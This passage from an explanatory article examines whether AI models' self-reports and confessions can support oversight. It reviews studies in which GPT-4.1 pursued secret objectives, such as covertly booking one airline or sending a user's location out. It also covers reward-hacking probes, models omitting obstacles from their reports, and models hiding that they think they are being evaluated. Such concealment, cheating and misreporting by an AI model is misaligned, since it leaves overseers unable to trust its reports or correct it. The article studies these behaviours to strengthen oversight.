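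Confessions were also often less useful than the first model's written reasoning when another model had to judge whether a hint or bias had affected an answer. Barak and colleagues did not find this surprising, since they had trained the first model to report broken rules, not influences.

The model may not need inside information to confess. It can reread its answer and count the words, as another model could. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can also draw on the activations from its earlier work, including information it never put into words, but they have not yet tested whether this helps. The obvious test would be to compare how accurately the model reports its own misconduct and another model's, similar to the comparison between models in *Looking Inward*.

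### From admitting mistakes to revealing hidden objectives

Some tests do give models a reason to lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second one it was told to keep strictly confidential. In one case, it had to book flights for conference visitors but secretly choose only American Airlines, even when other airlines were much cheaper. In another, it had to send a user's location to an outside email address.

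The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on material unrelated to secrets. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The model learned to give both kinds of answer, then to say truthfully whether its answer had been correct.

They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of secret objectives that the model admitted) and precision (the share of its admissions that were true):

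F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The original model always denied having a secret objective, so it scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98 on average and made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use if caught did not change how many true details it revealed.

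This is a large change for 770 examples, but they mainly made the model more willing to report. The secret objective was in its instructions, so it only had to repeat what it could read. It completed the objective in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, but the scoring treated an admission as correct whether or not it had done so, so its admissions reflected what it had been told to do rather than what it had done. Most of the information came from the text. When Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about work by the original GPT-4.1, it detected secret objectives only slightly less well, though it revealed fewer details and the cover stories worked better.

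The training worked much less well when the model learned only to admit wrong answers that the researchers had supplied. It then revealed no details of its secret objectives, and detection fell sharply on two tasks. One explanation is that the training has little effect unless it corrects dishonesty. Learning to give wrong answers, without learning to admit them, lowered the accuracy of the model's admissions on similar questions from 99 to 72 per cent, so training it to admit its errors then had dishonesty to correct.

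The training also generalised much better when the model's statements matched its own beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong. Li and colleagues took difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, which was correct, produced hardly any honesty about secret objectives, while training it to call them true produced much more.

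The training also made the model less obedient in general, which may explain part of the result, since the model had to disobey a confidentiality instruction to reveal its secret objective. In a separate test, it followed the system's instructions over a conflicting user request 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, but they recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require disobedience. They also warn that the method may not work for objectives acquired in training, since the model may be unable to put those into words.

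Cooney, Africa and Irving describe a related problem with studies of lying in *Did you lie?* Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to say false things, but many of these models can't be shown to believe the opposite. A model that has come to believe a false statement isn't lying when it repeats it, so a detector that doesn't flag the statement may be right. Similarly, a model's confession can be honest and still omit an objective that its self-monitoring doesn't register.

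Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely did better than models that had only been given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat them. The study tested detectors rather than models trained to confess, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting the near-perfect score in *Spilling the Beans* to hold for other kinds of secret.

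### Leaving out the obstacles

Reports can also mislead by omission. Suppose a model has to update a program, but one of the files it needs is missing. It does what it can and accurately describes the parts it finished, but doesn't mention the missing file, so a reader would think the work was complete.

The model may have noticed the problem and not reported it, or it may never have noticed. An overseer could ask it to list anything that got in its way. If it then mentioned the file, it may have been able to do so all along, much as Qwen2.5-Coder reported injections only after its prompt changed. But the request might instead have made it check its work more carefully and find the problem for the first time.

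An overseer can easily verify that a file is missing, and a confession that lists every instruction should mention it. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give honest answers only to the questions its developers thought to ask.

### Would a model that reports better also behave better?

None of these studies tests whether better self-monitoring changes the behaviour it describes. Li and colleagues come closest, finding that GPT-4.1 completed its secret objectives and avoided detection by another model about as often after their training as before. But GPT-4.1 answered questions only after finishing the task, and nothing in its training rewarded it for stopping. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misconduct rather than prevent it.

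Testing for causal coupling would take two further experiments. In the first, researchers would alter an internal state that contributes to misconduct, such as a model's preference for one airline, while keeping the text the same. An accurate report should change with the preference. Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran this kind of test with injected concepts, but no one has run it with confessions. In the second, researchers would strengthen or weaken the signal behind the report and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to stop, check its work or ask for help.

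Training models to act on their confessions could bring back the problem that separate rewards were meant to solve. If admitting to cheating meant losing the reward for the answer, training would again discourage admissions. Developers could instead ask for a report before the model submits its work, and let it correct anything it admits without losing reward. They would then need to compare its final answers with those of a model that had the same chance to revise but wrote no report.

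## What the cases share and what they predict for oversight by self-report

Self-monitoring can fail at three links: from internal state to signal, from signal to report, and from signal to behaviour. The table compares the main cases in people, animals and models.

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | Which link failed | How secure the finding is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people judging stripes | Strength of the stripes | Accuracy, roughly | State to signal | Dozens of studies agree, but not on the cause |
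| Choice blindness | The photograph people received | The choice they had made | State to signal | Clear when the reason fits only the rejected face |
| GY's blindsight | Loss of visual cortex on one side | Accuracy, once researchers matched the two sides | State to signal or signal to report | Strong for GY, weaker for other patients |
| Frontal patients judging dots | Loss of anterior prefrontal tissue | Accuracy and average confidence | State to signal | Seven patients, and another seven kept the ability |
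| Rats waiting for water | Orbitofrontal cortex switched off | Choices and average waiting time | State to signal or signal to behaviour | Four rats |
| Dorsolateral stimulation, original task | Activity in the frontal lobe | Accuracy | State to signal, if any | Weak, with no convincing replication |
| Pulses to the visual cortex | Noise in the visual signal | Probably the cut-offs for feeling sure | State to signal | Six people, with support from monkeys |
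| Gemma rating its answers | Activations just after the answer | The answer | None: the rating followed the signal | Good, but from one research group |
| Models trained to predict their accuracy | Subject of the questions | The training | State to signal, on unfamiliar subjects | Ten small models, with one subject as the exception |
| Qwen2.5-Coder denying injections | The instructions | The injection | Signal to report | Strong for the denials, untested for their cause |
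| Models trained to detect steering | Training in detection | The steering | Signal to behaviour | Weak, because training damaged the models |

Researchers designed most of these experiments to separate self-monitoring from performance, so the table doesn't show how often the two separate in ordinary use. It also makes the human failures look easier to locate than they are. Researchers studying GY must infer from his answers, ratings and bets alone whether he lacked a signal or discounted one he had. With Gemma, researchers changed the signal itself and found that the rating changed with it.

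### Five predictions

The human cases suggest five ways a model's self-reports could mislead, though they can't provide an error rate for those reports. Experiments on models now bear on most of the five.

Being good at a task should not guarantee being good at judging one's own answers. People who do a task equally well can differ widely in how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, and the evidence from models also supports the prediction. DeepSeek R1 withdrew most of its correct answers in Cacioli's tests, and Moran and Whiting found almost no self-knowledge in a group of models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the prediction is weak, since a single able model with poor self-monitoring would confirm it. The stronger claim that ability makes no difference looks doubtful, because GPT-4o had a much larger advantage than GPT-3.5 in predicting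 its own replies, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections better than the other Claude models in Lindsey's experiment.

The cases also predict that a system that monitors itself well in one domain may do so badly in another. The frontal patients judged their answers about words normally but their answers about dots poorly. Results from language models support this prediction. Models that Yax and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to doubt many of their consistent errors in that subject, but not in medicine. Gemma was much worse at checking some of its answers about how two sentences relate than at checking its trivia answers. The causes probably differ, because the patients had lost brain tissue, whereas a model's self-monitoring seems to weaken as questions get further from its training. Either way, a model's good record of checking its trivia answers is little guide to how far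 an overseer should trust its confidence in legal advice.

GY's denials suggest that "no" is poor evidence that a system has registered nothing. Of the five predictions, this one has the best support from models. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has altered Qwen2.5-Coder's activations. Under the ordinary instructions, the model answered "no" 99.7 per cent of the time after an injection and 99.8 per cent of the time without one, so a denial leaves her estimate at 10 per cent. With the document about introspection added, a denial lowers it to about 6 per cent, while an admission raises it to about 85 per cent. The 85 per cent figure depends on a very small false-alarm rate, but an admission is still much stronger evidence than a denial when a model rarely makes false admissions.

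However, some trace of an injection reached the answer position even in a network with random weights, so finding a signal when a model denies the injection doesn't mean that the model could have used that signal.

Pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate and more confident, which suggests that a disturbed system may stay confident. This is untested in language models. The closest experiment found the opposite, as Gemma's ratings collapsed when Kumaran's group deleted the content of its answers. But the deletion removed what Gemma was supposed to judge, rather than adding noise to it. A proper test would add random noise to the activations while a model is choosing its answer, leave them alone afterwards, and record both accuracy and confidence.

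Variance neglect predicts that a system can report high confidence less often while making more high-confidence errors. Models tend to report high confidence readily, like an observer with low cut-offs. Take the earlier observer whose signal averages −2 or +2 and who feels sure beyond −1 or +1. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 and her cut-offs stay the same, her share of high-confidence answers falls from 84 to 77 per cent, but her high-confidence errors rise from about 0.1 to 2.3 per cent of all answers. An overseer who watched only average confidence would think the system had become more careful, when confident mistakes had become about 17 times as common. If a model's evaluation after the answer is separate from the process that chose it, it should catch many of those mistakes, so the same experiment would also show how independent that evaluation is.

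The last prediction is that self-reports rely on easily available proxies. People explain their choices with general theories about causes, and Singh and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's work on memory, in which people's apparent insight into what they have memorised can come from a feeling of familiarity. Models also relied on proxies. Their confidence followed a shared estimate of which questions are hard, or how consistently they would give the same answer, and Qwen3 235B defaulted to "apple" when it couldn't identify an injected concept. Proxies don't fully explain self-reports, though, because the models in *Looking Inward* predicted their own replies better than other models could.

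### Where the analogy is weak

Human patients show that certain failures are possible, but their cases can't establish that a language model fails for the same reason, and patients and models are very different in some respects.

Models learn from a great deal of human writing about doubt, regret and changes of mind, so a model could convincingly report uncertainty it doesn't have. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses this as the gaming problem, in which any test that relies on what a model writes may reward it for imitating people who have the state in question. Zakharova compares a model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which can be detailed even though the character never had a thought. People can also learn to say what is expected, as Phillips suspects GY sometimes did. The rats in the waiting experiment had no human descriptions of confidence to imitate, so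 in that respect their behaviour is cleaner evidence than anything a chatbot writes.

Developers also train models' self-descriptions directly when they reward particular ways of talking about feelings or inner states. When researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, it reported injections far more often. A model's denial may therefore reflect its developer's policy, which has no good parallel among the patients. GY may have wanted to please the experimenters, but nobody adjusted his brain until he gave approved answers about his vision.

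Zakharova also argues that people who feel a headache can be wrong about its cause but not about whose headache it is. A model that judges itself from the text of a conversation has no such guarantee, because the same text would support the same judgement about another system. Zakharova applies this to an experiment in which Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had a model estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The model could have inferred the setting from the text it had just written. This is a serious objection if the question is whether the model introspects, but it may not matter to an overseer who treats the report as a review of the transcript and not as inside knowledge.

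The comparison favours models in one respect, because researchers can read their activations, alter them and run the same question again. Singh and colleagues draw a lesson from the long dispute over whether animals monitor their own uncertainty. Researchers kept finding simpler explanations for behaviour that looked like self-monitoring, and they made progress when they combined behavioural evidence with brain recordings. With open models, researchers can combine behavioural and internal evidence from the start.

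### Two meanings of "second-order"

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a second-order confidence architecture, while Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established second-order computation in language models. These claims don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

Kumaran and colleagues use the term in Fleming and Daw's sense, for a partly independent check on an answer, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. Singh and colleagues use it for a computation that represents the system's own states, such as having guessed. They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program not only use the values in its memory but also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

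Checking an answer doesn't require knowing how it was produced. A magazine fact-checker can find a wrong date in an article while knowing nothing about how its author worked, and she would find it just as easily in another author's article. The evidence for Gemma is of this kind, since Gemma could check GPT-4o's answers in the same way as its own. A model could also register that it had guessed without having a separate judgment about whether the guess was right.

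Singh and colleagues list three properties that would strengthen the case that a signal represents the model's own processing, though none would prove it. The signal should generalise in a way that suits its supposed content. Later processes should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge or change course. And it should be possible to separate the supposed content from the cue that triggers the signal. Gemma's evaluation hasn't met the third condition. It arguably meets the second, since it affects ratings and error detection, but those effects are as consistent with a judgement about the answer as with one about the model's processing.

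Philosophers disagree about how much people do this themselves. On one view that Singh and colleagues mention, a person asked whether she believes it will rain answers by considering whether it will rain, not by inspecting her beliefs. If that is right, Gemma's way of checking an answer is more like human self-knowledge than it first appears. Singh and colleagues criticize a stronger claim, that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their hidden states.

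An overseer can use this distinction to decide which questions she can reasonably ask. To answer "Is this answer correct?", a model needs only the kind of evaluation found in Gemma. "Did you guess?", "Why did you choose this supplier?" and "Has anything interfered with your processing?" are about the model itself, and the evidence that it can answer them is much weaker.

### The case for asking models about themselves

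Asking a model what went wrong takes little effort and no access to its activations, so customers and outside auditors can do it even when they can't inspect a commercial model's internals. An open-ended question can also reveal a problem that nobody has built a detector for.

Admissions have been informative in the tests so far, because models trained to make them rarely admitted to things they hadn't done. In OpenAI's letter-writing experiment, the admissions became more accurate as the answers got worse, which is what an overseer would hope for if a model began to cheat.

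Asking a model for a separate account of what it did also becomes more valuable if the reasoning it writes before answering no longer shows this. Overseers have relied on reading that reasoning, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers expect it to become less useful as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

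Ethan Perez and Robert Long propose training models to introspect, using questions about the model that researchers can check, and then testing whether the resulting reports are reliable enough to use on questions that nobody can check. They are interested in whether AI systems are conscious, where researchers have no known answers to check against. Oversight is an easier application, because developers can stage misconduct and know what an honest report should contain. Plunkett and colleagues found encouraging evidence that training on some preferences improved GPT-4o's reports about others that the training had not created.

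### The case against relying on the answers

The Perez and Long proposal depends entirely on accuracy carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them, and training has most often fallen short here. The models that Yax and colleagues trained fell back on consistency when the subject was unfamiliar. Gemma learned to detect every injection without getting better at related tasks. The near-perfect admissions in *Spilling the Beans* concerned objectives that the model could read in its instructions, and may be little evidence of whether a model would admit to objectives it picked up in training.

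The gaming problem makes this worse, because a system that practices giving accurate reports is also practicing giving reports that graders accept, and the two look the same on familiar tests.

A model can fail to report its errors without being dishonest. OpenAI attributed most missed confessions to confusion, and Gemma confirmed most of its own wrong answers with no apparent motive to deceive. Gemma's results with wrong answers invented by GPT-4o suggest that the gap in knowledge that causes an error often also keeps the model from noticing it. Gemma's d' was 1.67 for judging its own trivia answers. With the invented answers, it ranged from 2.57 for the most plausible to 5.08 for those from an unrelated subject, and Gemma also became less inclined to say yes. Self-review should therefore work better for slips than for errors caused by ignorance, which a second model with different gaps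 may be better at catching.

On present evidence, an overseer can reasonably use a model's admissions as leads, but she has much less reason to conclude from its denials that nothing is wrong.

### Reading activations directly

Activation monitors use probes to read a model's internal states directly, without relying on the model to report them. A probe can therefore detect a state even if the model doesn't disclose it when asked, and no one has to find the right wording for a question.

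Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, a form of cheating in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it as it happens. The title's claim that models know they are cheating goes further than probes can show. A probe that separates cheating from honest work shows that the activations differ, but the difference might reflect what the model is doing without the model representing it as cheating. This distinction may not matter if the goal is only to catch cheating.

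A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a more open-ended method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model learns to turn an activation into a description in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When the researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and they backed up these findings with other methods.

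The descriptions are still text from a language model, and training doesn't directly reward them for being true. A description could include an invented detail and still be good enough to rebuild most of the activation. Unlike an ordinary self-report, this method provides a check on what the words leave out, through the rebuilt activation, but a fluent description still deserves some of the suspicion we would have of a model's confession.

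Lindsey, at Anthropic, describes tools of this kind as useful for catching problems that a model's outputs don't reveal, but not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The British government's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

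When misconduct is rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves cheating, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of it with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over 100,000 runs, it would flag 95 runs that involved cheating and about 1,000 that didn't. Asking the model about each flagged run could help to sort them, but only if its report adds information that the monitor hasn't already used. In Gemma, the probe's score closely matched the model's own verdict. If they matched because both draw on the same signal, asking the model would add very little.

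Monitors also have the incentive problem that confessions were meant to solve. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe fires, training may teach it to cheat less, or to cheat in ways the probe misses.

### What would make a self-report usable as evidence

The experiments suggest several checks, which test different things.

- Known cases. Developers can stage runs with planted mistakes, missing files and opportunities to cheat, mix them with clean runs, and publish two rates: how often the model admits a real problem, and how often it admits one that wasn't there.
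- An outside reader. Another model should get the same transcript and the same questions. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, proposed by Siyuan Song and others, on which a self-report must be more reliable than any method that would cost an outsider the same or less. If a second model does equally well, the report may still be true, but it has no special authority.
- A changed state with unchanged text. The report should change when researchers alter only the state it describes. They also need to separate the state from its usual cues. If a model seems to recognise interference by the size of its activations, the test should include large activations without interference, and interference that leaves the size normal.
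- A changed question. A choice between several possible faults avoids the cut-off that made GY and Qwen2.5-Coder say no. Rewording the question helps too, since a report that changes with the wording may be measuring the wording.
- Later behaviour. Changing a model's signal of doubt should change how much it checks its work. Without this link, an accurate report can help the overseer but won't make the model any more careful.

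An overseer needs more or fewer of these checks depending on how she plans to use the reports. Known error rates are enough if she only wants leads, just as someone can use a metal detector without knowing how it works. The interventions become important when she wants to rely on reports in situations she can't stage, such as a long project with unfamiliar tools or an attempt at deception that nobody has thought of. Error rates from staged cases may not hold in those situations, and the best reason to expect that they will would be evidence that the report depends on the state it describes.

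Self-reports would also need retesting whenever the model changes. OLMo began to detect injections after training that didn't target introspection, and a developer could also remove such an ability without noticing.
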